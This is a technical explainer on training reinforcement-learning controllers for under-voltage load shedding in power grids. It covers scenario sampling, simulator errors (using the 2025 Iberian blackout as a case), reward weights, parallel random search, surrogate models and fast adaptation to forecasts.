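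Critical clearing time is an imperfect guide to choosing buses for this controller, because it measures the risk that generators fall out of step, while the controller is mainly meant to handle stalled motors. A fault in a hot city far from any large power plant could stall thousands of air conditioners even if every generator stayed stable. Choosing buses by location as well probably makes up for some of this.

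For a separate test on the western United States, PNNL had data from a real grid. The utility PacifiCorp supplied 30 planning cases and 1,008 cases from its energy management system, the software that control rooms use to monitor the grid. The team also analysed 1,459 cases covering all four seasons. The control-room cases recorded conditions that had occurred, but they contained only power flows. The planning cases included the data on how equipment responds to a fault.

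### Why representative samples miss rare combinations

An average day is a poor basis for emergency training because averaging removes the extremes. The average of a windy night and a calm one is a moderately windy night, which may pose no problem. Latin hypercube sampling preserves the extremes of each variable, but it does not guarantee that extreme values of several variables will occur together.

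Suppose that inertia is very low in 5% of hours, renewable output is very high in 5%, and an important line is out of service in 5%. If these conditions were independent, all three would occur together in one hour out of 8,000 on average. Two months of hourly data would have about a 17% chance of including such an hour, and a random sample of 100 hours would have about a 1% chance.

Very low inertia and very high renewable output are not independent, because wind and solar plants displace the conventional generators that provide inertia. If inertia were very low in half of the hours with very high renewable output, the two would coincide about 11 hours a year, ten times as often as if they were independent. Those hours could matter a great deal, but 100 randomly chosen cases would still probably include none of them.

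Equipment failures can also be correlated. *Spatially Dependent Sampling of Component Failures for Power System Preventive Control* (2025) studies hurricanes, in which the same wind damages many lines at once. Sampling each failure independently missed severe scenarios that correlated sampling found, and so underestimated the risk. The Texas scenarios contain one fault each, so they include multiple failures only if the simulated fault causes further trips.

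A longer record helps. *Smart Sampling of Representative Hourly Power Generation Scenario with High Renewable Penetration* (2024) selects cases from a full year of simulated plant schedules, taking season and time of day into account. But the subset is meant to be statistically representative, so rare hours remain rare in it. Designers who want a policy to handle those hours have to add them deliberately. If they add many, such emergencies will be overrepresented in training, and the policy may become too quick to shed load in milder cases. Designers can correct for this by giving the added cases less weight, but they need to estimate how often such cases really occur.

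### Where the simulator differs from the grid

Modeling customers' equipment is a large source of error in grid simulations. At 0.7 p.u. voltage, an electric heater draws about half its normal power. A load modeled as constant power draws its normal power and 43% more current, while a stalled air conditioner draws several times its normal current. A simulator with the wrong mixture of these loads will predict the wrong voltage recovery. Huang and colleagues added composite load models to their simulated Texas grid. These models represent the demand at a bus as a mixture of motors and other equipment. The right mixture changes with the temperature and the time of day, and as people replace their air conditioners.

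Rooftop solar complicates load shedding further. At midday a feeder may be sending power back to the grid, so disconnecting it removes generation. Power Magazine reports that existing schemes often disconnect such feeders by accident, and that the panel suggested preventing this while a feeder is exporting power. If a simulator represents such a feeder only as a small load, a policy could learn that shedding it is harmless.

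Protection settings on real equipment may also differ from those in the rules or in the model. A model based on the grid code would have missed three problems in Spain, according to the same account of the panel's findings. Some plants had overvoltage protection set below the required limits. Some disconnected immediately, without the delay that would have let a brief voltage spike pass. Several large conventional generators provided the required reactive power less than 75% of the time.

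The Texas project varied the loads, generation and faults between scenarios but used a single dynamic model, so the rules for how equipment responds stayed the same. Huang and colleagues point out that this is normal industry practice. A planner who studies a few dozen faults can at least inspect each result and question the odd ones, but a training program runs the same model millions of times and may find actions that work only because of an error in it.

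### Checking a model against a recorded disturbance

Engineers can test a model by replaying a real event. For a single power plant, they feed the recorded voltage and frequency at its connection point into the model and compare the simulated real and reactive power with the measurements. For a whole grid, they reconstruct the operating condition just before the disturbance. They then apply the recorded faults and disconnections in order and compare the simulated voltages, frequencies and power flows with the record. If the simulation and the record differ, they look for wrong settings or missing equipment, correct the model, and ideally check it on another event.

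Building the simulated grid requires detailed measurements. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, used recordings from phasor measurement units at 74 places in Spain. These instruments measure voltages and currents many times a second against a common clock. Collecting such data from many companies can be slow. According to Power Magazine, the panel recommended a permanent framework for sharing data, so that legal negotiations would not delay future investigations. It also recommended a standard procedure for creating a common grid model immediately after a major event.

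A simulation can closely match the record of a real event and still be misleading. A slow voltage recovery could mean that many motors stalled and soon disconnected, or that fewer stalled and stayed connected longer. Models based on either explanation might reproduce the record, but they would give different estimates of how much load to shed. An event also tests only the equipment it affects, so even a perfect replay of an ordinary short circuit provides little evidence about how well the model represents overvoltage relays that never operated.

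Once a model reproduces an event, engineers can change one thing and run it again. In *Incidente 28 abril 2025 Informe del Operador del Sistema*, the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica reports simulating the blackout with its direct-current link to France in a different control mode. The alternating-current lines to France still disconnected. Red Eléctrica (2026) also cites simulations by panel members from outside the company in which the blackout did not occur when certain conventional generators absorbed more reactive power. The operator has an interest in this result because it shifts responsibility to the generators, but Power Magazine's account of the panel's report supports the general finding that more reactive power capacity could have prevented the cascade.

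If this result is right, the grid could have survived that morning's events in a training simulator where every generator followed the rules.

### What varying the model during training can repair

When models are uncertain, training can vary them from one rollout to the next, which roboticists call domain randomization. For load shedding, the training program might vary the share of air conditioners at each bus, the voltage at which they stall, and the time before their own protection disconnects them. A policy that has to do well in all these versions must estimate how the motors are behaving from the measured voltages, because it cannot rely on one exact recovery curve.

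This can compensate for errors in numbers, provided the true values lie within the range the designers chose. But a policy trained to handle the worst plausible motors may shed more load than necessary when the real ones are better. The values also have to vary together in realistic ways. A heat wave increases the number of air conditioners running across a whole city, so drawing a separate random share for each bus would average out the extremes, as with the independent failures in the hurricane study.

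Varying parameters cannot add something that the model leaves out. If the simulated solar plants have no overvoltage relays, changing the motor settings will not make those plants disconnect. Changing the settings also won't reveal an inverter response that happens within a single cycle if the simulator leaves it out. The designers have to add the missing equipment before they can vary its settings.

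### Whether the scenarios would have included the Iberian blackout

A scenario set built for low-voltage events, like the Texas one, would not have included the blackout of 28 April 2025.

| | Texas load-shedding scenarios | Spain, 28 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Two summer months | Spring, with low demand |
| First event | One short circuit | A fall in wind and solar output within a minute |
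| Voltage problem | Too low | Too high |
| Further losses | Only those that the model's own relays produce | At least nine generation disconnections |
| Useful response | Shed load | Absorb more reactive power |

The season matters because lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, which raises voltage. In a report published by La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, the Spanish government's committee of inquiry attributes the tendency toward high spring voltages in Spain to this effect. Many wind and solar plants ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to real power, so a fall in their output raised voltage further. If a group of plants absorbs 20 units of reactive power for every 100 MW it generates, a 500 MW drop in output leaves 100 more units on the grid. The lines also carry less power, so they produce more reactive power.

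Hourly data would have hidden the drop in renewable output. In Power Magazine's timeline, about 500 MW of large renewable generation began reducing output at 12:32:00. Another 208 MW from smaller plants fell or disconnected, and the first major trip followed at 12:32:57. Weather records may not reveal such changes either. Earlier that morning, solar output fell suddenly while electricity prices were negative, and the government's committee found no weather that would explain it. The committee concluded that the most plausible reason was producers responding to the price.

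The grid was short of equipment that could absorb reactive power quickly. Choosing training scenarios from hours with low inertia or unusually high renewable output would not have helped much, because neither filter measures that shortage. Red Eléctrica (2025) says inertia that day was above the level ENTSO-E recommends, and Power Magazine describes wind and solar output as normal for the season. In the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe.

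The usual planning rule, N-1, covers the loss of any single element, so it would also have missed the event. Red Eléctrica says that its studies before the event met every security criterion, and that the disconnections amounted to at least N-9. There are far too many possible combinations of nine losses to simulate them all. But these losses were related, because each disconnection raised the voltage and made the next more likely. A simulator with the real protection settings could therefore have produced the whole sequence from the first trip alone.

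Sources disagree somewhat about what such a simulation would need. Red Eléctrica blames plants that disconnected incorrectly and generators that did not control voltage as required. EPRI, in a review paid for by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, points to the small number of voltage-controlling generators scheduled that day, the lowest recorded in 2025. One generator had become unavailable the night before, and the operator had not replaced it. The number of generators running is part of the operating condition, so better sampling could have covered it. Poor voltage control and wrong relay settings belong to the dynamic model, so sampling more operating conditions would not have found them while every scenario used the same model. The panel identified several interacting causes, so a realistic scenario would probably need both the low number of generators and the faults in voltage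 control and relay settings.

Designers could have anticipated parts of the April 2025 blackout. EPRI describes persistent overvoltage in Spain, with limits repeatedly exceeded and frequent disconnections. But ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the first blackout in continental Europe in which generators disconnected in a cascade as voltage rose. Designers therefore had no earlier blackout of this kind in the region to validate a model against.

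Adding the event to the Texas scenarios would not have been enough, because that controller can only shed load, which tends to raise voltage. According to the government report, Spain's automatic schemes disconnected 2,037 MW of hydroelectric storage pumps as frequency fell, and about 1,400 MW of other demand by the third of six steps. Frequency still fell past the threshold for the last step less than two seconds after the first pumps disconnected.

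A controller meant to prevent such a blackout would need other actions, such as switching shunt reactors or changing how much reactive power inverters absorb. Its reward would also have to penalise high voltage, whereas the load-shedding reward penalises only low voltage. Even a controller that can only shed load needs some overvoltage scenarios in its training to learn when to leave customers connected.

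## Training the controller in the hours available

In 2020, Huang and colleagues aimed to move training from days ahead of operation to hours ahead, so that designers could use a more recent forecast. They chose a random search over the policy's weights, which is simple and can run on hundreds of processors at once.

### Measurements, actions and reward

In the 300-bus problem, the policy can shed load at 46 buses, all in one zone of the network. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the voltages at the zone's 154 buses and the fraction of load still connected at each of the 46, for a total of 200 numbers. It returns 46 numbers between 0 and 0.2, each giving the share of one bus's original load to disconnect in that step.

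The 39-bus controller from 2019 used deep Q-learning, which needs one network output for every possible combination of choices. That would be impractical with 46 buses, but a policy that returns an amount for each bus needs only 46 outputs.

After each step, the training program computes a reward:

r = c₁ΣΔVᵢ − c₂ΣΔPⱼ − c₃u.

ΔVᵢ is the voltage shortfall at bus i, written as a negative number, or zero if the bus meets the requirement. ΔPⱼ is the load that the policy sheds at bus j in that step, in per unit. The last term, u, penalises invalid actions, such as shedding load during normal operation or at a bus that has none left. The designers choose the weights c₁, c₂ and c₃. The required voltage rises with time:

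| Time since the fault cleared | Required voltage |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.33 s | 0.70 p.u. |
| 0.33 to 0.5 s | 0.80 p.u. |
| 0.5 to 1.5 s | 0.90 p.u. |
| After 1.5 s | 0.95 p.u. |

For example, a bus at 0.85 p.u. one second after the fault clears has a shortfall of 0.05. If any voltage is still below 0.95 p.u. after four seconds, a fixed penalty replaces the formula. This penalty is 1,000 points per step on the 39-bus network, instead of 10,000. The best possible total over the event is zero.

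### How the weights trade lost load against slow recovery

Huang and colleagues set c₁ to 260, c₂ to 150 and c₃ to 3 for the 2019 controller. With these weights, the penalty for a bus that is 0.1 p.u. too low is 26 points per step. In one of their tests, 20% of the load at bus 4 was 40 MW. If one per unit of load means 100 MW, the usual convention, the penalty for shedding that block is 60 points, so shedding it is worthwhile if it ends the shortfall at least three steps sooner. If four buses are each 0.1 p.u. too low, the penalty is 104 points per step, and shedding the same block is worthwhile if it speeds up recovery by a single step. Doubling c₂ would raise the penalty for shedding the block to 120 points and favour policies that wait longer before shedding.

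The failure penalty outweighs both terms. By the same convention, one failed step on the 39-bus network incurs the same penalty as shedding 667 MW, so training strongly favours shedding extra load over missing the four-second limit.

The formula leaves out some things that matter to a utility. It counts each megawatt once, when the policy sheds it, regardless of how long customers wait for power to return. It also uses one weight for all buses, so the penalty for shedding a megawatt is the same at a hospital as at a warehouse. Raising voltage above the required curve adds no reward. Huang and colleagues consider this reasonable, since the goal is to meet the standard with as little shedding as possible. But training then doesn't directly reward the policy for leaving a margin in case real motors recover more slowly than simulated ones.

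Choosing the weights takes trial and error. The team first simulated random actions to find a sensible range for each weight. They then trained policies with several combinations from those ranges and kept the one that performed best. A full training run took 21 hours, so trying ten combinations one after another would take almost nine days. Total rewards under different weights are on different scales, so a fair comparison has to be based on the voltages and the load shed.

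Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a reward that has no weights to tune. While voltages are below the curve, each step's score is the total shortfall, expressed as a negative number. Once they meet the curve, the score is the percentage of load still connected. Meeting the curve therefore always scores better than missing it, and load shed early lowers the score at every later step. This saves the designers some work, but the formula still fixes how much a given shortfall counts against a given loss of load, and a utility might prefer a different balance.

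### Augmented random search, step by step

Many reinforcement learning algorithms improve a neural network by calculating a gradient, which shows how the reward would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradients are hard to obtain from a detailed grid simulator, in which motors stall and relays trip suddenly. Augmented random search instead tries out random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. Each round, or iteration, has six steps:

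1. Draw N random directions. Each direction δ is a list of numbers as long as the list of weights, θ.
2. For each direction, make two trial policies, θ + νδ and θ − νδ, where ν sets the size of the change.
3. Run both policies through the same scenarios and average their total rewards, which gives r⁺ and r⁻.
4. Rank the directions by the better of their two rewards and keep the best b.
5. Update the weights: θ′ = θ + α/(bσ) Σ(r⁺ − r⁻)δ. Here α is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for the directions kept.
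6. Reduce α and ν slightly, then start the next round.

Suppose a policy has only two weights. One round tries the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and keeps both, so b is 2. Increasing the first weight gives a reward of −90 and decreasing it gives −110. For the second weight, the rewards are −105 and −95. The standard deviation of these four rewards is about 7.9. With a step size of 0.1, the change is

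0.1/(2 × 7.9) × [20 × (1, 0) − 10 × (0, 1)] ≈ (0.126, −0.063).

The first weight rises and the second falls by half as much, because the first made twice as much difference to the reward. Dividing by σ makes the size of the update independent of the scale of the rewards, so multiplying all four rewards by ten would leave the update unchanged.

The failure penalty strongly affects this calculation. Suppose decreasing the first weight also caused one failed step on the 300-bus network, so that its reward was −10,110 instead of −110. The change would then be about (0.116, −0.0001), so the second weight would hardly move, although the evidence about it was the same. Training therefore tends to eliminate failures first and reduce unnecessary shedding later, when most trial policies no longer fail.

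Random search also tests a consistent strategy in each rollout, such as shedding load a little earlier everywhere, because a trial policy keeps its altered weights for the whole event. Algorithms that add noise to each action can make a policy shed load in one step and hold back in the next for no reason. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (2020) adds safety constraints to the same kind of random search.

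The original version of the algorithm used linear policies, in which each action is a weighted sum of the measurements. These scored worst on the 39-bus network, so Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of neural network. An ordinary network needed the last ten sets of measurements, or 70 numbers. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, needed only the latest set of seven. The two networks learned about equally well, but the LSTM took half as long to train.

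### The cost of a training run

On the 300-bus network, each round of training tries 128 directions, with two policies per direction and nine scenarios per policy, for a total of 2,304 rollouts. The full 500 rounds take about 1.15 million rollouts of eight seconds each, or 107 days of simulated grid operation.

The nine scenarios combine three fault buses, drawn each round from a list of nine, with fault durations of 0, 0.05 and 0.08 seconds. A duration of zero means no fault, so a third of the rollouts test whether the policy leaves a healthy grid alone.

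The policy has two hidden layers of 64 units and roughly 75,000 weights. Even 128 random directions explore only a small part of the possible changes to those weights, and each update uses only the best 64 directions. Huang and colleagues also tried 32 and 64 directions. Training with 128 converged in fewer rounds and reached a better final reward, but each round needed twice as many rollouts as with 64 directions and four times as many as with 32.

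The rollouts within a round are independent, so they can run at the same time. In the team's parallel version, called PARS (parallel augmented random search), a central program sends the current weights to workers. Each worker handles one or more directions and passes each scenario to a separate process. The processes return rewards and the statistics needed to normalise the measurements, and the central program updates the weights. With 1,152 processor cores, each combination of direction and scenario can have its own core, which runs two rollouts per round.

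Training ran 136 times faster on 1,152 cores than on three, about a third of the ideal 384-fold speedup. One likely reason for the shortfall is that every core has to wait for the slowest rollout before the next round begins. Huang and colleagues nonetheless describe the scaling as almost linear, with no sign of levelling off.

### From 21 hours to 10, on a much larger network

Deep Q-learning took 21 hours to train the 39-bus controller in 2019, without parallel computing. PARS took about 5.5 hours for the same network in 2020, using nine cores of one processor. The comparison is loose because the computers and permitted actions differed. PARS finished sooner because it could spread the work over more cores, but it used more computation in total, almost 50 core-hours, since it needs much more simulated experience. Its 300 rounds come to 86,400 rollouts, or almost 7 million control steps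 if each rollout lasts eight seconds, compared with 1.2 million steps for deep Q-learning.

For the 300-bus network, the team reports that parallel computing cut training from about 40 days to less than 10 hours. Forty days would be too long to make use of almost any forecast of wind or solar output. With a 10-hour run, a utility could start training in the evening and have a policy for the next day. However, the utility would need access to a large computing cluster, and the same approach took 110 hours on the Texas grid.

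Huang and colleagues compared PARS with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that favors actions that turn out better than expected and limits how much each update can change the policy. They trained each method five times on 500 cores, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in a run. PARS was about five times faster and reached a similarly high reward every time. PPO's results varied widely and were worse on average, even with the same amount of simulated experience.

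Such variation matters if a utility has to train a new policy every day, because a bad seed could leave it without a usable one. However, five runs are a small sample, and PARS's developers ran the comparison. They changed some of PPO's settings and left the rest at the software's defaults. PPO has more than 20 settings and PARS has five main ones, so more tuning might have helped PPO more. PARS's ease of tuning is an advantage when time is short, but a better-tuned PPO might have matched its results.

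The trained policies differed less than the training runs. The team tested the best PPO policy and a PARS policy on 170 faults, covering 34 buses and five durations. The PARS policy scored higher in 162 cases, but the PPO policy failed to restore voltage in only three.

### Control results against fixed relays

PARS scored higher than the fixed under-voltage relays on 168 of the same 170 faults. In one case, a 0.1-second short circuit at bus 23, the relays left five buses below the required voltage. PARS, PPO and model predictive control restored the voltage at every bus, and PARS shed the least load. The scores were −824 for PARS, −877 for model predictive control, −927 for PPO and −21,902 for the relays.

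The relays look about 25 times worse on the last score, but most of that score comes from the failure penalty. Each failed step carries a 10,000-point penalty, so the score can include at most two. Voltage may have returned to 0.95 p.u. soon after the four-second limit, or the simulation may have stopped there. The relays missed the standard, but the test gives little indication of how much harm customers would have suffered.

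The team tested 120 faults on the 39-bus network, and PARS scored higher than the relays in every case that required load shedding. After a 0.08-second fault at bus 3, PARS shed about 100 MW less than the relays and met the curve, while the relays did not. The tests on both networks used new fault locations and durations but did not vary the load or generation before the fault, so they provide no evidence about unexpected wind or solar output.

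In their 2019 study of deep Q-learning, Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of conditions. They ran 960 scenarios with four load levels, from 80% to 120% of normal, and two versions of the air-conditioner model. In 462 of the scenarios, voltage would have recovered too slowly without load shedding. The learned controller scored higher than the relays in 92% of those 462.

Half of the scenarios used air conditioners whose stall voltage and stall time were 10% higher than in training, while model predictive control kept using the original values. The two methods were almost even when its model was correct, with the learned controller ahead in 57% of cases, but the learned controller was ahead in 91% when the model was wrong. The learned controller had never trained on the altered air conditioners either, so this is direct evidence that a policy can tolerate a small error in its simulator.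 The test covered only one kind of error, on a small network.

### Replacing most of the simulation with a learned model

Because simulation takes up most of the training time, a faster surrogate for the simulator could help more than a better search algorithm. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests such a surrogate on the 300-bus network. A neural network predicts how voltages and connected load will change over the next 0.1 seconds, and PARS evaluates policies mostly on these predictions.

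The reported training time fell about eightfold, from about 6,500 seconds to 800, while the number of samples from the real simulator fell 40-fold, from about 600,000 to 15,000. Training time fell by less partly because the surrogate also takes time to train and run. The 6,500-second baseline was already much shorter than the 10-hour run from 2020, and it used a faster simulator, a smaller policy network and fewer directions than that run.

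The main risk is that small errors accumulate. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so an error of 0.001 p.u. per step, always in the same direction, would grow to 0.04 p.u. after four seconds. A bus that should recover to 0.97 p.u. would then appear to reach only 0.93, below the 0.95 limit, and the search would be misled by a success scored as a failure. To reduce this effect, the researchers trained the surrogate to predict five steps in a row from its own earlier predictions.

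The surrogate also needs retraining as the policy improves. It first learns from data in which the fixed relay rule, with some random noise added, controls the load. A better policy sheds load in different places and at different times, which takes the grid into states absent from that data. The training program therefore runs each updated policy in the real simulator and regularly retrains the surrogate on the new results, mixed with a quarter of the original data.

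The researchers also changed the reward. In the original version, a tiny error near 0.95 p.u. could trigger the full failure penalty. They softened it to

−R × exp(−τ[Vmin − (0.95 − d)])

for voltages within a distance d of the limit. R is the full penalty, Vmin is the lowest voltage and τ controls how quickly the penalty falls. At the bottom of the band the policy receives the full penalty, which shrinks as voltage approaches 0.95. A policy that just misses the standard therefore scores better than one that misses it badly, so the search can tell which way to go.

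Finally, before the random search, they used imitation learning to train the policy to copy the relay rule's actions from the data already collected for the surrogate. The rule is not very good, but copying it gave the search a better starting point than random weights and made training less likely to diverge. Zhang and colleagues similarly store examples of relay actions alongside the policy's own experience, so that training includes some reasonable responses from the start.

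The surrogate-trained policy averaged a score of −3,860 in 132 test scenarios, less than 1% worse than the −3,829 averaged by a policy trained entirely in the simulator. The tests covered 27 fault buses absent from training but used the same four operating conditions. The policy also received the fault's location, start time and duration as inputs. A real controller would need another system to identify the fault quickly and correctly, which could use up some of the time saved by a fast policy.

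A learned surrogate for the simulator can help in tasks other than load shedding. *Uncertainty-Aware Transient Stability-Constrained Preventive Redispatch* (2024) trains a policy to adjust power plants before a fault, so that their generators stay in step if one occurs. With a conventional simulator, 2,000 rounds of training took 98.5 hours. A surrogate reduced this to 15.7 hours, and running copies of it in parallel reduced it further to 4.3 hours. But the surrogate learns from a conventional simulator, so it will at best reproduce that simulator's errors and may add its own.

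### Starting with easier cases

Curriculum training begins with easy scenarios and adds harder ones as the policy improves. For load shedding, it might start with short faults under light load, then move to longer faults under the heavy load of a hot afternoon. If a new policy fails in every scenario, the results give little information about which changes help, so easier cases could make early training more useful.

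The clearest measurements come from a different task, switching grid connections to relieve overloaded lines. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a curriculum cut training time from 350–460 minutes to 301–360. When training also included a simulated opponent that disrupted the grid, the curriculum cut the time by about half, from 87–124 minutes to 46–60. The final policies were no better than those trained without a curriculum. *Curriculum-based Reinforcement Learning for Distribution System Critical Load Restoration* (2022) applies a curriculum to restoring power to essential customers after an outage.

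A saving of 15 to 50% is useful but small compared with the savings from parallel computing or a surrogate. Designers also have more settings to tune, because they must decide which cases are easy and when to move on to harder ones. PARS takes a simpler precaution on the 300-bus network by including all three fault durations in each round, so no round can by chance contain only severe faults or no severe faults.

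### Training one zone at a time

Low voltage is largely a local problem, so designers can divide a network into zones and train a smaller policy for each. Mukherjee, Huang and colleagues, in *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the 39-bus network into three zones, whose policies took 36, 44 and 53 minutes to train. Meanwhile, the researchers trained a coordinator that observes the lowest voltage in each zone and chooses which policies to activate.

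After a fault at bus 15, the policy for the zone containing that bus could not restore the required voltages on its own. With the coordinator, the system met the required voltage curve after the same fault. Activating every zone after every fault might also restore voltage, but it would shed load unnecessarily.

The whole process took 2.29 hours, compared with 5.7 for a single policy covering the whole network. Much of the saving came from training the policies at the same time, since the four runs would have taken about 4.5 hours one after another. The coordinator alone took 2.26 hours, so it could become the bottleneck on a larger grid, although Mukherjee and colleagues limit its training to a few faults from each zone.

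The single policy was also a fairly weak baseline. Its network had two layers of only 16 units, and it failed to restore all voltages after a fault at bus 16. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as a sign that a central policy needs a larger network, which would take even longer to train. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training one. If conditions changed in only one zone, their method might also let a utility retrain that zone's policy and keep the others, though they did not measure this benefit.

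### Training times in 2026

Some training runs still take many hours despite faster methods. In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026) trained ten policies with PPO on a network of only nine buses, using five random seeds for each of two reward functions. Each run of 500,000 steps took an average of 15 hours, or about 0.11 seconds per step.

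Their policies prepare the grid for faults rather than respond to them. At each step, a policy can switch a line, change a generator's output or adjust its voltage setting. One reward covers overloaded lines and operating costs, and the other also includes damping, which measures how quickly oscillations die away. Calculating the second reward requires checking the flows after the loss of each line and analysing how the whole system oscillates, which probably explains part of the long training time.

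On 500 new sequences of changing load, the policies that also trained on damping scored between 56.6 and 58.9, while those trained without it scored between 51.2 and 53.0. A do-nothing rule, which acted only when a line was at risk of overload, scored −7.2. Better damping also went with longer critical clearing times. In all 20 cases that Papadopoulos and colleagues checked, the grid could survive a longer fault under the new policy than under the do-nothing rule. A policy that acts before a fault might therefore leave the emergency controller with less to do. Results were similar for every seed, which suggests that PPO can train reliably on a small problem. The researchers leave larger networks and shorter training to future work.

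### Moving the simulation to graphics processors

In 2020, Huang and colleagues chose ordinary processors because the tools for simulating grid dynamics did not run on graphics processors (GPUs). Running those simulations on GPUs could make training much faster, judging by results in robotics. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) reports that GPU simulators have cut training from days or weeks on thousands of processor cores to hours on a single GPU. These simulators keep the measurements, actions and rewards in the GPU's memory, which avoids slow transfers to and from the main processor.

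Some power-system tasks already benefit from this. *PowerZooJax* reports training speedups of 8 to 780 times over simulation on ordinary processors. The largest was in a task that coordinates batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads on a 141-bus distribution network, where training time fell from about 17 hours to 79 seconds. But each step in that task covers half an hour, and the simulator calculates only steady power flows, not how motors and generators behave during a fault.

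GPUs suit steady-state calculations because they can solve the same equations for many cases at once. *SABLE* (2026) solves batches of power-flow problems up to 253 times faster than a common tool on an ordinary processor. *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (2026) describes a solver that loads a grid onto the GPU once, then calculates the flows with different lines and transformers disconnected. For load shedding, such software could prepare the starting conditions of many rollouts, but this is only a small part of the work because the 1,600 steps of dynamic simulation would still follow.

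GPU simulation of fault dynamics is at an earlier stage. *jaxdae* (2026) presents software that can simulate many faults, clearing times and load levels in one batch. The paper illustrates the method with a 10-second simulation of a 14-bus network but doesn't check the results against an established simulator. The software is also differentiable, meaning it can calculate how a small change in an input would affect the result. A training program could use this to compute gradients directly, without trying hundreds of random changes. Sudden events would still cause difficulty, because small changes in a policy's weights may have no effect until one of them trips a relay.

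Learned simulators also run quickly on GPUs, but they need training on each new grid. *Extending Grid Foundation Models for Phasor-Domain Dynamic Simulation* trained a model, DynGridFM, on nine grids and then tested it on a larger one. Even after further training on 400 simulated events from the new grid, its typical error was at least six times as large as on the original nine. The earlier training still reduced the data needed from the new grid, since the model was as accurate with 64 events as one trained from scratch on 128. DynGridFM was trained on load changes and 50-millisecond faults, with no controller shedding load afterwards. To be useful for training a load-shedding policy, it would also have to predict how the grid responds to each of the policy's actions.

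## Updating the controller as the forecast improves

A utility that trains a load-shedding policy overnight will use it the next day on a grid that no longer matches the forecast. Clouds may have cut solar output, or a hot afternoon may have switched on more air conditioners than expected. The forecast is much better an hour ahead, but a full training run would take too long by then. In a 2021 paper, Huang and colleagues therefore split the training into a long run the day before and a short adjustment just before use. Their method is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to adapt to new tasks with little further experience. Each task is one operating condition combined with one set of air-conditioner characteristics.

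### From day-ahead training to real-time use

The day before, the training program runs the policy through a range of forecast conditions and possible faults. If conditions change little from day to day, the utility can skip this stage and reuse its existing policy.

Between an hour and five minutes before operation, engineers simulate the grid condition the latest forecast predicts and adapt the policy to it. They still don't know where a fault will occur or how long it will last, so they adapt it to many possible faults at once.

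The adapted controller then goes into use without further changes. Huang and colleagues expect the last forecast to be wrong by about 1 to 2%, and they rely on the neural network to cope with an error of that size.

### Searching for a few numbers

An ordinary policy π(s) turns measurements s into an action. The adaptable version is π(s, c), where c is a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, that stays fixed throughout an event. With the same weights and measurements, the policy might shed load early at many buses given one vector and wait given another. The meaning of the numbers is learned in training, which shapes them into whatever small set of adjustments helps the policy most across the training conditions.

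The training program looks for weights θ that score well once each condition has its best vector:

θ* = arg max over θ of the average, over conditions E, of [max over c of J(c, θ; E)],

where J is the expected total reward. Solving both parts together would be very slow, so the program alternates. It holds the weights fixed and searches for the best vector for each of three sampled conditions. Then it holds those vectors fixed and improves the weights with 20 rounds of the team's random search, PARS. It repeats this cycle 25 times. Adaptation consists of the vector search alone, for the one condition in the latest forecast.

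That search uses Bayesian optimization. After each trial, a statistical model estimates the score μ of every untried vector and the uncertainty σ of that estimate. The next trial uses the vector with the highest μ + κσ, where κ sets how much the search favours vectors with uncertain scores. Suppose κ is 2. A vector close to a good earlier one might have an estimated score of −3,000 and an uncertainty of 100, so its μ + κσ is −2,800. A vector far from any earlier trial might have an estimated score of −3,400 and an uncertainty of 500, which gives −2,400, so the search tries this vector first.

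Adaptation is much quicker than retraining because it searches so few numbers. The policy has roughly 75,000 weights, and random search needs many thousands of trial policies to improve them. Each vector search during training took 32 trials. If adaptation took the same number, with 102 faults per trial, it needed about 3,300 rollouts, compared with 4.6 million for training. However, adaptation can only choose among behaviours that training has already made available through c.

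The idea comes from robotics. In *Learning Fast Adaptation with Meta Strategy Optimization*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained a four-legged robot in simulation with a vector of two numbers, then searched for the best vector on the real robot in 15 trials of up to five seconds each. The robot learned to drag a weakened leg and to climb a slope, although it had trained only on flat ground.

Because the robot's trials took place in the real world, they could compensate for errors in its simulator. A utility cannot stage 102 short circuits, so it runs its trials in the simulator. Adaptation can therefore correct an outdated forecast, but not errors in the simulator itself, such as simulated air conditioners that stall less easily than real ones.

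### The 300-bus experiment

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the 300-bus load-shedding problem, using conditions that differed from training in several ways:

| | Training | Adaptation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load in the controlled zone | 4 conditions, 100 to 150% of normal | 9 conditions, 83 to 160% | The same 9, shifted by 2 to 3 percentage points |
| Air-conditioner models | 1 | 4 others | The same 4 as in adaptation |
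| Faults | 18 | 102 | 40 |

Training took 11.6 hours on 1,152 processor cores, about two hours longer than for a standard PARS policy. Adapting to one condition took 14.1 minutes. The nine load conditions and four air-conditioner models made 36 combinations, each with its own vector. Testing each combination on 40 faults gave 1,440 scenarios.

The adapted policy scored higher than the standard one in 94.69% of the scenarios. In 88 scenarios, about 6%, it restored the required voltages where the standard policy failed. In the earlier example of a fault at bus 26, the adapted policy shed the same amount of load as model predictive control (MPC).

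Four of the nine load conditions, covering 640 of the 1,440 scenarios, lay outside the training range. Huang and colleagues do not score these 640 separately. Even if they included every scenario in which the adapted policy failed to beat the standard one, the adapted policy would still have scored higher in about 88% of them. That is good evidence that it has an advantage moderately far outside the range, though a policy can score higher than one that fails and still not achieve an acceptable recovery.

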